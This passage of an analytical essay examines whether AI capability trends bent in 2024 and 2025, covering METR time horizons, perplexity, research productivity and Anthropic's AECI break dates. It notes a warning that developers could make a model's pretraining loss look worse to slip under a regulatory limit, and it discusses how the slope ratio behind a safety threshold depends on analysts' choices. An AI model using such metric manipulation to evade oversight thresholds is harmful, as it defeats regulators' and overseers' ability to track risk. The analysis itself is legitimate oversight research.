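Refitting the index with only benchmarks from before 2024 would be a more direct test. Lewis expects this to weaken the speed-up only mildly, and so wouldn't treat a remaining speed-up as proof that it is real. The older benchmarks also separate recent models poorly, because many of those models score near the top.

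### Whether time horizons confirm the bend

Epoch AI says the bend it dates to April 2024 is consistent with a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizons in October 2024. It later found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures. Lewis suspects that the measures share a flaw, in which case their agreement is not persuasive.

METR's original suite combined very short software tasks, known as SWAA, with a set of longer tasks called HCAST. The short tasks make up roughly the easiest quarter of the suite. Lewis finds that models' scores began to rise faster once they passed about 25%, near the point where the short tasks end and the longer ones begin.

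Exact-match scoring could explain this. If a long task consists of 20 short steps that must all succeed, raising the success rate on each step from 90% to 95% raises success on the whole task from 12% to 36%. A gain of 5 percentage points on short tasks therefore becomes a gain of 24 on long ones. METR fits one logistic curve to both sets, and that curve can't be shallow for the short tasks and steep for the long ones.

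Lewis finds that Claude Opus 4.6's estimated horizon oddly falls by about 25% when the data are changed so that it passes every short task it had failed. With no failures on short tasks, the fitted curve becomes steeper and reaches 50% success at a shorter task length. This is good evidence that the two sets fit together badly, but it doesn't show that the mismatch is large enough to produce the whole bend.

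If the mismatch explains the bend, the slow growth among early models came from the short tasks, and growth should stay at the faster pace as models move through longer tasks of the same kind. A forecaster who returned to the old doubling time because the bend was an artefact would probably underestimate future horizons.

Lewis also doubts that capability is proportional to the time horizon. The essay estimates a horizon of 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for Opus 4.6. If every minute counted equally, that one update would be a larger advance than all previous AI progress combined. Using logarithms avoids this conclusion, but that is also a choice of scale. Human completion times tend to grow exponentially with a task's difficulty relative to the person's ability, so the exponential growth of horizons may partly reflect this pattern in human times.

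### METR's change of tasks

In January 2026, METR measured largely the same models with a different set of tasks, which provides a natural experiment. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, bringing the total from 170 to 228.

| Models included | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | New pace ÷ old pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 onwards | 196 days | 196 days | 1.00 |
| 2023 onwards | 165 days | 131 days | 1.26 |
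| 2024 onwards | 109 days | 89 days | 1.23 |

The top row hardly changes because METR reused its old estimates for models from before 2023. In the other rows, measured growth became about a quarter faster, though the models' abilities hadn't changed. METR's estimates for two early versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. Between the later of those GPT-4 versions and Claude Opus 4.5, the horizon doubled 5.1 times on the old tasks and 6.5 times on the new ones.

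METR had also switched to new testing software, but three models that it tested with both programs had almost the same horizons on the new tasks. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty. The new estimate of 131 days is just inside the old 95% interval of 129 to 211 days. But that interval allows for an entirely new set of tasks, and METR kept 155 of the old ones, so the two estimates should differ by less than the interval allows.

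METR lists estimates from both the old and the new tasks for seven models. The models rank in the same order on both, but the gaps between them differ. Measured in doublings, the step from GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.5 was about twice as large as the step from o3 to GPT-5 on the old tasks, but smaller than that step on the new ones. Noise could explain some of this difference, because the individual estimates are uncertain. Even so, a single gap between two models is not reliable evidence of a break.

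The evidence of acceleration within the re-measured period barely changed. Growth since 2024 was 1.52 times as fast as growth since 2023 on the old tasks, and 1.48 times as fast on the new ones. These periods overlap, so the ratios don't compare growth before and after a break, but they suggest that changing the tasks affected both rates about equally. The test is limited because both suites contain the join between short and long tasks that Lewis criticises.

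### Shorter horizons inside the laboratories

Benchmark tasks are tidier than most real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR-style horizons with data that OpenAI and Google have released about their internal AI use. Naam estimates each model's benchmark horizon from its ECI score. At an 80% success rate, the estimates are 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. For the overall frontier on 1 September 2026, the estimate is 26.7 hours, or 133 times OpenAI's central figure, which implies an internal horizon of about 12 minutes.

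This is a strong warning against reading a benchmark horizon as the length of job an AI can take over. But a constant gap in level does not affect a change in slope. If internal horizons were always one thirty-third of benchmark horizons, both would have the same doubling time and the same bend. Similarly, a uniform error in METR's human timings would leave its doubling time unchanged.

Part of the gap may come from impossible tasks, an objection Naam lists among critics' responses. Suppose 15% of real assignments can't be completed because, say, essential information is missing. To succeed on 80% of all assignments, an agent would have to complete 94% of the feasible ones. With a success curve of steepness 0.7 per doubling, that requirement shortens the 80% horizon about fourfold. If the share of impossible tasks stayed the same, this factor would not change from year to year.

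Naam's claim about growth is more relevant. OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's trend predict. If that continues, agents are improving more slowly on ordinary research work than on benchmarks. But four months is a short period, and staff may give agents messier tasks as the agents improve. The data also all come from after 2024, so they can't show whether progress changed speed that year. OpenAI could test this by running models from 2023 and 2024 on the same sample of internal tasks.

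### Perplexity as an alternative scale

OpenAI's chief scientist has proposed a measure that avoids both benchmark difficulty and human timings. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that developers should compare models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining. If the model gave probabilities p₁ to pₙ to the n tokens that actually came next, then

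log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) ÷ n

A model that always assigned the correct token a 50% probability would have a log-perplexity of 0.69, and lower values are better. Researchers also call log-perplexity the pretraining loss. Its units don't depend on which other models or benchmarks exist.

On the log-perplexity scale, the break comes in 2026, and the change in 2024 is absent. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) uses OpenAI's figures for 13 models, measured on held-out code from the company. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, or 7.1 times as fast. GPT-4 had a log-perplexity of about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), and OpenAI's first reasoning models barely improved on it.

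The main reason is that pretraining loss doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning that comes afterwards, as Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). The table sets OpenAI's losses beside the models' scores on the Anthropic ECI (AECI), Anthropic's internal version of the index. AECI scores aren't comparable with the public ones. The figures come from 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on Kaplan's reply.

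| Model | Log-perplexity | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores 12 points lower on the index. Since no rescaling can reverse the order of two models, perplexity and the index must measure different things. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly identical losses, while their AECI scores rose from 130 to 140.5. So a flat loss curve in 2024 is not evidence that capability progress was steady. Kaplan describes loss as a lower bound on capability but not an upper one (Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*).

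In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated how much progress is not reflected in perplexity. Ivanov fitted the ECI scores of 19 open-weight reasoning models to their release dates and the perplexity of their base models. At a fixed perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, about half of the 13.3-point yearly rise in the best open models. The result was similar whether Ivanov measured perplexity on code or web text.

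If OpenAI's progress had the same composition, making the part linked to perplexity 7.1 times faster would raise the total to more than 50 ECI points a year, and nothing like that has happened. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), METR estimates that improvement in loss has sped up four- to tenfold, but capability measures show no equivalent change. The 50-point calculation assumes that equal reductions in loss always bring equal gains on the index, which may well be wrong.

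As another explanation, METR hypothesized on 5 December that models may differ in how well they use multiple output tokens, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Perplexity measures prediction one token at a time, while a reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before it answers. A model could therefore become much better at prediction without improving as much on long tasks.

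The 2026 bend in loss may also be temporary. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI struggled to scale up pretraining for two years and then released the accumulated improvements within a few months. In that case, the steep section is a delayed jump that a two-line fit would misrepresent as a lasting change of slope. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects a measurement artefact, and that OpenAI acknowledges having little held-out data. Mowshowitz doubts that an artefact explains the curve, but notes a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change in how its models divide text into tokens.

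Perplexity would become less reliable if regulators or companies used it as a limit. Kaplan warns that developers could make a model's loss look worse without weakening the finished product, for example by changing the end of pretraining. A company would lose almost nothing by doing this, because customers don't pay for low loss. Lowering an ECI score, however, would usually mean selling a worse model or misreporting its results.

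## Data and researcher-years as denominators

Rescaling capability can remove a bend in its trend, and so can plotting it against something other than time. Besides compute, analysts could use the amount of training data or the working time of researchers, measured in researcher-years. Researcher-years are suited to testing whether research has become faster, but laboratories publish little about who does their research. Training tokens look easier to count, but their value varies more and more.

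### Research productivity

Economists have measured progress per researcher in many industries. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, define

research productivity = growth rate of the technology ÷ number of researchers

The best-known example in "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" is the density of computer chips, which has grown steadily by about 35% a year since the early 1970s, doubling about every two years. Each doubling came to need more than 18 times as many researchers as at the start, so research productivity fell by the same factor, or 6.8% a year. This decline isn't visible in a plot of chip density against time, which shows no break or slowdown.

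Bloom and colleagues estimate the number of semiconductor researchers by dividing firms' total research spending by the pay of university-educated workers, which gives the number of researchers the money could have hired. The result depends heavily on which spending they include. In the 2017 working-paper version, the fall in research productivity ranges from 8-fold, on a narrow definition of relevant research, to about 350-fold if Intel stands in for the whole industry. Intel did only 0.4% of the industry's research in 1971, so the growth of its research is a poor guide to the industry's. Measuring AI research by OpenAI's staff alone would risk the same mistake.

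Treating exponential growth as the normal case is also a choice. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a commentary on the paper, finds it unsurprising that going from 32 million to 64 million times the original density takes more people than the first doubling did. If research output were measured in transistors added instead of doublings, output per researcher would have risen more than 100,000-fold. ECI points behave more like doublings, because each one multiplies the odds of success.

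### The idea production function

Output per researcher can fall because researchers duplicate each other's work or because they have already found the easy ideas. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* separates these effects with a standard formula from growth economics, the idea production function:

growth rate of A = θ × E^λ × A^(−β)

A is the efficiency of the technology, E is research effort and θ is a constant. λ allows for duplication. If λ = 1, doubling effort doubles the growth rate, but if λ = 0.5, it raises the growth rate by only 41%. β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β = 1, every doubling of A halves the growth rate that a given effort produces. AI research needs both people and compute for experiments, so *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) makes E a function of both.

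When effort and efficiency grow at steady rates, the two parameters combine into a single number, the returns to research:

r = λ ÷ β = growth rate of A ÷ growth rate of E

If r = 1, efficiency doubles each time effort doubles.

| Field | Measure of research effort | r |
|---|---|---|
| US economy | Research spending ÷ pay | 0.3 |
| Computer chips | Research spending ÷ pay | 5 |
| Stockfish, a chess program | Tests of proposed changes | 0.83 |
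| Computer vision, reinforcement learning and two kinds of mathematical solver | Authors of relevant papers | Medians above 1 |
| Language models | Published papers | Above 1 |
| Language models | OpenAI's staff and compute | 0.96 |

The first two values follow from Bloom and colleagues' estimates of β, with λ set to 1. Epoch AI estimated the next two rows. It trusts the Stockfish figure most because developers record the gain from every change to the program. However, that figure has a standard error of 0.15, so the true value could exceed 1. For each of the other four fields, Epoch AI had only one average growth rate.

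The last two rows draw on Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. Their figures for OpenAI have compute growing 3.7-fold a year and staff 2.3-fold, while software efficiency triples. They give compute about two-thirds of the weight, because that is roughly its share of research spending. With growth rates in natural logarithms,

r = 1.1 ÷ (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) = 0.96

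Cunningham and colleagues arrive at about 1 by assuming that both efficiency and research effort triple every year.

None of the estimates for language models is solid. Paper counts for language research miss ideas from other fields, such as residual connections, which came from computer vision. Measuring only one company's staff and compute leaves out academic research, which probably grows more slowly, so including it would raise r. But *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) found that dividing one growth rate by another probably overstates the returns for computer chess by a lot. The figures of 0.96 and 1 rely on the same shortcut.

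If research effort triples every year while efficiency keeps tripling, research productivity in AI falls by two-thirds a year, compared with 6.8% for chips. Analysts should therefore expect progress per researcher to fall steeply in normal times, and look for breaks as departures from that decline.

### Why a one-off boost should fade

The formula also implies that a sudden increase in research effort raises the pace of progress only temporarily. Suppose λ = 1, effort triples every year and progress is steady. If effort then doubles overnight and keeps tripling every year, the pace immediately doubles. But researchers then use up the easy ideas faster, so the pace is only 20% above its old level after one year and 6% after two. A one-time improvement in research methods that doubled θ would have the same effect. Doubling the pace permanently would require effort to start growing ninefold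 a year, and even then the pace would take about a year to reach 1.8 times its old level.

The speed-up in the ECI hasn't faded like this. The record score kept rising at almost the same pace into mid-2026, which is evidence that a one-off boost to research isn't the whole explanation. The comparison is rough, because growth in compute also raises capability directly, and a lower λ would make the boost fade more slowly.

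A new research direction might also come with its own supply of easy ideas, which a formula with a constant β can't represent. Bloom and colleagues found this pattern in cancer research, where the years of life saved per clinical trial rose from 1975 to the mid-1980s and then fell, from more than 8 per 100,000 people to just over 1 by 2006. If reasoning models opened up a similar direction, research productivity could have risen for a few years before resuming its decline.

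### How fast research staff have grown

The available figures give little sign of faster hiring, which could also have kept up the pace. Cunningham and colleagues collected estimates that total staff at the leading laboratories grew two- to threefold a year from 2023 to 2025. The Information reported that Anthropic grew from 85 to 300 people during 2023 and OpenAI from 375 to 770. *Trends in economic inputs to AI* reports, from later Epoch AI data, that OpenAI was growing 1.7-fold a year and Anthropic threefold. Business Chief's *Inside OpenAI's Plans to Keep Pace with Competitors* reports that OpenAI planned to grow from about 4,500 employees to 8,000 by the end of 2026, a 1.8-fold increase.

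OpenAI's percentage growth in headcount slowed after 2023, while Anthropic's stayed about the same or slowed a little. But these figures count all employees, and OpenAI's plan includes sales and product staff. A laboratory could therefore have moved many people into research on reasoning without changing its total. Yearly counts of researchers by research area would show whether this happened, but no laboratory publishes them. Market-research firms also often publish higher headcounts than those in the media reports that Epoch AI uses.

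### Counting training data

Data looks like a convenient denominator because developers sometimes publish the number of tokens they train on. Meta trained Llama 1 on 1.4 trillion tokens, Llama 2 on 2 trillion and Llama 3 on 15 trillion, according to *Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025). Datasets in general have grown about 2.4-fold a year, and developers may exhaust the public stock of human-written text by 2028, according to projections cited in *Will LLMs Scaling Hit the Wall?* (2025). If all tokens were equally useful, a faster rise in capability without a faster rise in tokens would mean that models had begun to learn more from each token.

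Developers have become much better at filtering data. If a developer discards nine-tenths of a dataset and gets a better model from the rest, the token count falls tenfold while the useful data has arguably increased. The researcher Beren Millidge, whom Cunningham and colleagues cite, argues that most algorithmic progress is really data progress. On that view, the size of any break depends on whether an analyst counts a cleaner dataset as more data or as a better method. Spending on data might be a fairer measure, but Cunningham and colleagues found hardly any estimates of it.

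Token counts become even less informative when models write the training data. Developers now use this synthetic data from pretraining through post-training, as *RePro* (2025) describes. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), Meta used a substantial amount for Llama 3, and synthetic data works best in fields where a computer can check the output, such as mathematics and programming. The evidence is mixed in other fields, and training successive models on their predecessors' output can quickly make them worse.

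Even in mathematics, the value of an extra synthetic token depends on the size of the model and how many tokens it has already been trained on. Qin, Dong and colleagues (2025) found in *Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data for Language Models* that improvements levelled off at around 300 billion tokens. A model with 8 billion parameters reached its best performance at 1 trillion tokens, whereas one with 3 billion needed 4 trillion.

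The quantity of synthetic data also depends on inference compute, and its quality depends on the capability of the earlier model that generated it. In reinforcement learning, doubling the compute used for a model's attempts at problems roughly doubles the tokens it learns from. A regression on both compute and tokens would therefore count much of the same input twice. Reinforcement learning and synthetic data both became more important during the disputed period, so token counts are least reliable for that period.

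### One series, four denominators

In this invented series, capability rises by 5 points a year for three years and then by 10. The researcher-years are those worked in each year.

| Year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability score | 100 | 105 | 110 | 115 | 125 | 135 | 145 |
| Training data, trillions of tokens | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
| Training compute, year 0 = 1 | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 512 | 4,096 | 32,768 |
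| Researcher-years | 10 | 20 | 40 | 80 | 320 | 1,280 | 5,120 |

All three inputs grow exponentially, so the natural measure is points gained per doubling. Before the break, for example, compute doubled twice a year, so 5 points a year was 2.5 points per doubling.

| Denominator | Points before year 3 | Points after year 3 | Slope ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar year | 5 | 10 | 2.0 |
| Doubling of data | 5 | 10 | 2.0 |
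| Doubling of compute | 2.5 | 3.3 | 1.3 |
| Doubling of researcher-years | 5 | 5 | 1.0 |

Progress doubled in speed when measured against the calendar or data. Most of the break disappears when progress is measured against compute, and noise could easily hide what remains in such a short series. There is no break when progress is measured against researcher-years. The break would also disappear for data if better filtering had made the average token twice as useful every year after year 3, because useful data would then have grown fourfold a year, giving a slope ratio of 1.

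Dividing points directly by researcher-years, as in Bloom's definition, makes progress in the same series appear to collapse, from 0.06 points per researcher-year in year 3 to 0.002 in year 6. Unlike this ratio, counting doublings of effort allows for ideas getting harder to find.

### The danger of controlling for too much

Counting a change as a break only if it remains after controlling for every input at once can hide a real break, because capability also affects the inputs. Better models attract customers and investors, whose money pays for more chips and staff. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI's annualised revenue rose from $13 billion to over $40 billion in the year to August 2026, and that Anthropic's rose from $1 billion to $9 billion during 2025.

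Suppose a new training method adds 3 points a year directly and attracts investment in compute that adds another 5. An analyst who controls for compute will credit the method with only 3 points, although all 8 depended on it. The order of events doesn't always show what caused what. Laboratories fund much of their spending with outside investment, as Cunningham and colleagues note, so the money can arrive before the capability that investors expect.

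A regression also can't separate inputs that grow together. The online comment *I put roughly 50% probability on feasibility of software-only singularity* estimates that algorithms become three to four times as efficient each year, while research labour grows 1.6-fold and hardware fourfold. If the efficiency gain is 3.5-fold, hardware alone could explain the trend, with each doubling of hardware producing 0.9 doublings of efficiency. Labour alone could explain it equally well, with each doubling of labour producing 2.7 doublings of efficiency, and so could any mixture of the two.

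More data of the same kind would barely help. If two inputs have a correlation of 0.99, the standard error of each one's estimated effect is about seven times as large as it would be if the inputs were unrelated, so an analyst would need about 750 frontier models to match the precision that 15 would give with unrelated inputs.

One way round this is to take the weights from outside the series. Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, model AI progress as a product of computing resources and researchers. They set the weight on compute at 0.20, based on the share of output that research organisations don't spend on pay. They consider even several decades of yearly data too small a sample to justify extra free parameters. Their model follows the long-run growth of papers and patents fairly well, but performance on AI benchmarks improved faster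 than it predicts.

A weight based on research organisations in general may not suit today's AI laboratories, which spend far more on compute. Using a weight of 0.20 instead of 0.67 in the calculation for OpenAI raises r from 0.96 to 1.17. Experiments would be more convincing, and Ho and Whitfill propose giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets. Cunningham and colleagues suggest the cheaper option of asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the compute or both.

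Controlling for algorithmic progress, like controlling for effective compute, can make a break impossible to find. Most estimates of algorithmic progress are the performance gains that compute doesn't explain, so a breakthrough worth 10 points would raise the estimate by 10 points. Controlling for that estimate would then remove the same 10 points from the result.

Assuming that algorithms improve at a constant rate causes a milder version of this problem. Ho and Whitfill make that assumption to calculate the returns to research at OpenAI, though they acknowledge that reasoning models may have sped up algorithmic progress. The resulting value of r can't be evidence that progress was steady, because the calculation assumes it was.

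### Choosing the denominator

Analysts can avoid most of these problems by choosing a denominator that fits the question. An analyst predicting when models will reach a given capability level should measure past progress against calendar time, without adjusting for inputs, but still needs to predict whether budgets will keep growing.

To find out whether methods changed, analysts should hold compute fixed and let algorithms vary. This would remove part of the 2024 bend but probably not all of it, since training compute doesn't seem to have grown fast enough to explain a doubling of the slope.

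Researcher-years are the right denominator for testing whether research itself sped up, which would mean that research productivity fell more slowly than its earlier trend. Analysts should also allow for experimental compute and any research done by AI systems, since both can raise output per person. Staff figures for 2024 suggest that productivity did fall more slowly, but they are too crude to show by how much. Data is a useful denominator for the narrower question of whether models learn more from the same human-written text.

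Analysts should choose a denominator before they look at the results. Someone who tests all four at the 5% level and reports whichever shows a break could have a false positive rate of up to about 19% if the tests were independent. This is the same mistake as searching for a break date and then treating it as known in advance.

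## How the assumed break date changes Anthropic's capability trend

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which scored well above the company's earlier trend. In Anthropic's record of its own models, progress had become between 1.86 and 4.3 times faster, depending on the date at which an analyst lets the trend change.

### Three break dates

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview introduced the AECI, an internal index that combines about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Anthropic keeps only the highest-scoring configuration of each model and drops any model that didn't set a new company record. It then fits a line in two pieces and calculates the ratio of their slopes.

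Anthropic fitted the trend three times, placing the break at a different one of the three models before Mythos Preview each time. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an essay on Mythos Preview, gives the slopes for two of these fits, and the reference note *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* lists all three.

| Break placed at | Record-setters after the break | Points a year before | Points a year after | Slope ratio |
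|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | 3 | 14.8 | 29.6 | 2.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 2 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 1 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.3 |

The slope before the break hardly changes, because mostly the same models determine it wherever the break is placed. The slope after the break more than doubles when the break moves to Opus 4.6, because Mythos Preview is then the only later model.

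A simplified calculation shows why a later break makes the second line steeper. Suppose the two lines meet at the break and the second one passes through the newest model. Then

new slope = old slope + (points above the old line ÷ years since the break)

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, nine days after announcing Mythos Preview, it estimated the old slope at 13.6 points a year and placed Mythos Preview 5.8 points above the old trend line. If the trend broke at the release of Opus 4.6, 61 days before Mythos Preview, the new slope is 48 points a year. The new slope is 29 if the trend broke at Opus 4.5, 134 days before Mythos Preview, and 25 if it broke at Sonnet 4.5, 190 days before. The 5.8-point lead is the same in all three cases, but an earlier break spreads it over a longer period.

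A later break date also magnifies the effect of measurement error. If Mythos Preview's score were one point too high, the new slope would be too high by 6 points a year with the latest break date, but by only about 2 with the earliest.

The ratio of 4.3 may be too high even for a break at Opus 4.6. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* gives scores of about 153 for Opus 4.6 and 161 for Mythos Preview, read off Anthropic's chart. That gain of 8 points equals about six months of progress at the old pace. A slope of 67.4 would require a gain of 11 points in the same 61 days. Anthropic's figures from the Opus 4.7 release also imply a gain of about 8 points, which would make the ratio about 3.6.

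The choice of break date greatly affects forecasts. The essay assumes that a time horizon that had been doubling roughly every three months sped up in proportion to the AECI. The doubling time would then fall to 1.6 months with the lowest speedup ratio and 0.7 months with the highest. The essay describes Mythos Preview as probably an outlier.

The choice of break date also matters for Anthropic's safety policy, which sets a threshold at AI compressing two years of progress into one. That threshold corresponds to a slope ratio of 2, and the three break dates give ratios just below it, at it and far above it. The policy counts only acceleration caused by AI doing research, and Anthropic attributed this bend in the trend to human researchers. The company mainly uses the ratio to rule out acceleration caused by AI, since AI can't have sped up progress if progress hasn't sped up. All three dates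 show some acceleration, so the ratio couldn't rule out that AI contributed to it.

### Anthropic's checks

Anthropic removed families of benchmarks and groups of models from the data and found that the slope ratio stayed relatively stable. It also refitted the whole index at each earlier release, using only the data available then, to see whether every new model looks like a break when it first appears. Anthropic gives no figures for either check, so outsiders can't judge how unusual Mythos Preview was.

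Neither check can make up for a shortage of hard benchmarks. Most benchmarks in the index were too easy for Mythos Preview, so the few close to its level largely determined its score. Anthropic calls the selection of benchmarks its greatest uncertainty. It computed its error bars by refitting the index 100 times, each time with a random 80% of the benchmarks. These error bars show how much the score depends on particular benchmarks, but not whether the whole collection favours the model's strengths.

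Anthropic's later *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 provides a partial test because it uses 11 evaluations instead of the usual 25. Mythos Preview scored 158.3 on this smaller set, two or three points lower than on the April chart. But its lead over Opus 4.7 was 4.2 points, compared with about 4.5 on the larger set, so changing the benchmarks moved both models' scores by a similar amount. This is good evidence that Mythos Preview was ahead of Opus 4.7, but scores shouldn't be compared across system cards.

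### The models that came next

The spring releases looked like a return to the old trend. Opus 4.7 was 1.0 point above the old line, within the error bars. Opus 4.8 followed 42 days later and scored 1.4 points higher, a pace of about 12 points a year. Anthropic's *System Cards* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 (June) and Claude Opus 5 (July) also describe models that were no more capable overall than the company's best.

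Anthropic counts only models that set a record, so none of these models could lower the slope ratio. Anthropic reported that Opus 4.8 left the ratios unchanged. But by then more than seven weeks had passed since Mythos Preview without a new public record. If an analyst carries the record forward to the day Opus 4.8 came out, the gain of 8 points since Opus 4.6 covers 112 days instead of 61, and the average pace falls from 48 points a year to 26. A very steep final segment can therefore disappear if the analyst measures it a few weeks later.

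The spring results also suggest that the change was related to model size. Mythos models are larger than Opus models. If both families gain 14 points a year and Mythos models are always 5 points ahead, the company's record jumps by 5 points when the first Mythos model comes out. It then rises at the old rate, and neither family has improved any faster. This explanation fitted the scores well up to May 2026.

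### METR's chart with unreleased models

The autumn data make that explanation less plausible. METR staff examined Anthropic's internal data from August to October, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) includes a chart of the AECI that shows several unreleased models under labels such as "Model 3". Anthropic had the right to redact confidential information and removed most of the evidence METR found most informative.

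Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that the AECI has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). The trend line for the later period rises by about 29 points a year.

METR's rate is close to the slopes from two of Anthropic's three April fits. With the break at Sonnet 4.5 or Opus 4.5, the slope after the break was 29.6 or 28.8 points a year, respectively. With the break at Opus 4.6, it was 67.4, which would have raised the AECI by about 38 points between Mythos Preview and the end of October, compared with 16 points at METR's rate. METR's line also covers the models up to Mythos Preview, so the agreement is not entirely independent. But the extra half-year of data would have changed its slope substantially if the pace had been very different.

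METR's ratio still depends on how the analyst prepares the data. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) lists as a limitation that the ratio ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 across different analyses of the benchmarks. It drops to 1.4 when METR includes models from other developers. According to Bot Mutiny, METR suggests this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

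Another possible reason is that the rest of the industry had sped up earlier. nostalgebraist finds that each company's slope roughly doubled only once, OpenAI's in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025. The industry's record didn't speed up twice, because OpenAI held most of the records after the first bend and Anthropic caught up after the second. In Epoch AI's public scores, the record rose at a nearly constant pace from September 2024 to June 2026, even though Anthropic's own trend bent in October 2025.

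### Lines for public models and for single families

The trend in METR's chart depends heavily on the unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that someone looking only at public models could argue for a single step at Mythos Preview with no other change of pace. In Mowshowitz's view, the unreleased models rule that argument out. They also raise the slope ratio from about 1.7, in an earlier Anthropic system card, to about 1.9.

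Including internal models makes it harder to date models consistently, however. Anthropic had Mythos Preview in internal use on 24 February, 42 days before the public announcement. If an analyst dates public models by their announcement and unreleased ones by their first internal use, a year's worth of progress at the end of the series could appear to have taken about 46 weeks. That would make the slope 13% steeper, which is about the difference between 1.7 and 1.9. Dating every model by its first internal use would avoid the problem, but Anthropic publishes few of those dates.

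dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart in several ways, including with public models only, with Opus models only, and with the largest family available at each time. Two of the internal models have the same dates as public models, and the scores in each pair differ by 1.6 to 1.7 points. dprkay takes them to be different versions of the same underlying models. At 29 points a year, the difference amounts to about three weeks of progress.

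When dprkay left out the Mythos models, the remaining models rose by 34.8 points a year, faster than the Mythos line at 27 to 29. The two rates can't both last, because if the families were 4 points apart, about the gap between Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview, the smaller models would overtake the larger ones within six to eight months. dprkay suspects that Anthropic could now train its smaller models on the output of Mythos, which would let them catch up for a while, but thinks this is only part of the explanation.

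The line with a slope of 34.8 also doesn't fit the spring well. At that rate, Opus 4.8 should have scored 4 points more than Opus 4.7, but it scored only 1.4 more. Opus models seem to have improved slowly in April and May and much faster afterwards. By the autumn, Opus 5.5 was close to the Mythos line.

### A jump, a bend or both

The expected scores for the models before and after Mythos Preview depend on whether Anthropic's trend jumped or bent. The table gives the distance from Anthropic's old trend line in points. The first row is for an assumed bend, in which the slope rose from 15 to 29 points a year on 1 October 2025. The second is for an assumed jump that affected only Mythos models and was as large as Mythos Preview's measured lead.

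| | Opus 4.6, 5 February | Mythos Preview, 7 April | Opus 4.7, 16 April |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bend alone | +5 | +7 | +8 |
| Jump alone | 0 | +5.8 | 0 |
| Measured | about 0 | +5.8 | +1.0 |

The spring scores fit a jump better than a bend. The first column is weaker evidence than it looks, because Anthropic included Opus 4.5 and 4.6 when it fitted the old line, so the line would already reflect part of an early bend. Opus 4.7 is also a smaller model than Mythos Preview, so someone who favours the bend could argue that it was never meant to be at the frontier.

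METR concluded, though, that a jump alone can't explain the autumn scores. With only a jump, later Mythos models would stay about 6 points above the old trend line, whereas an increase in the trend's slope from 15 to 29 points a year would add another 7 points to their lead every six months.

dprkay found that a combination fits the chart quite well, with a jump at Mythos Preview followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one. Researchers need time to learn to use a new model, and later models need time to train, so dprkay also tried starting the steeper slope ten weeks after an early version of Mythos Preview. This raised the ratio to 1.69. The combination has the advantage of explaining both the spring and the autumn, and it implies a smaller lasting speed-up than METR's 1.9. But it is also the most flexible of the three explanations, and with so few models a flexible curve will fit well even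 if it is wrong.

More data should eventually separate the combination from a bend alone. If the old slope was 15 points a year, ratios of 1.63 and 1.9 imply new slopes of about 24 and 29, so the two lines move apart by only about 4 points a year. Changing the benchmark set has already shifted Mythos Preview's score by two or three points, so it would take most of a year to tell the lines apart.

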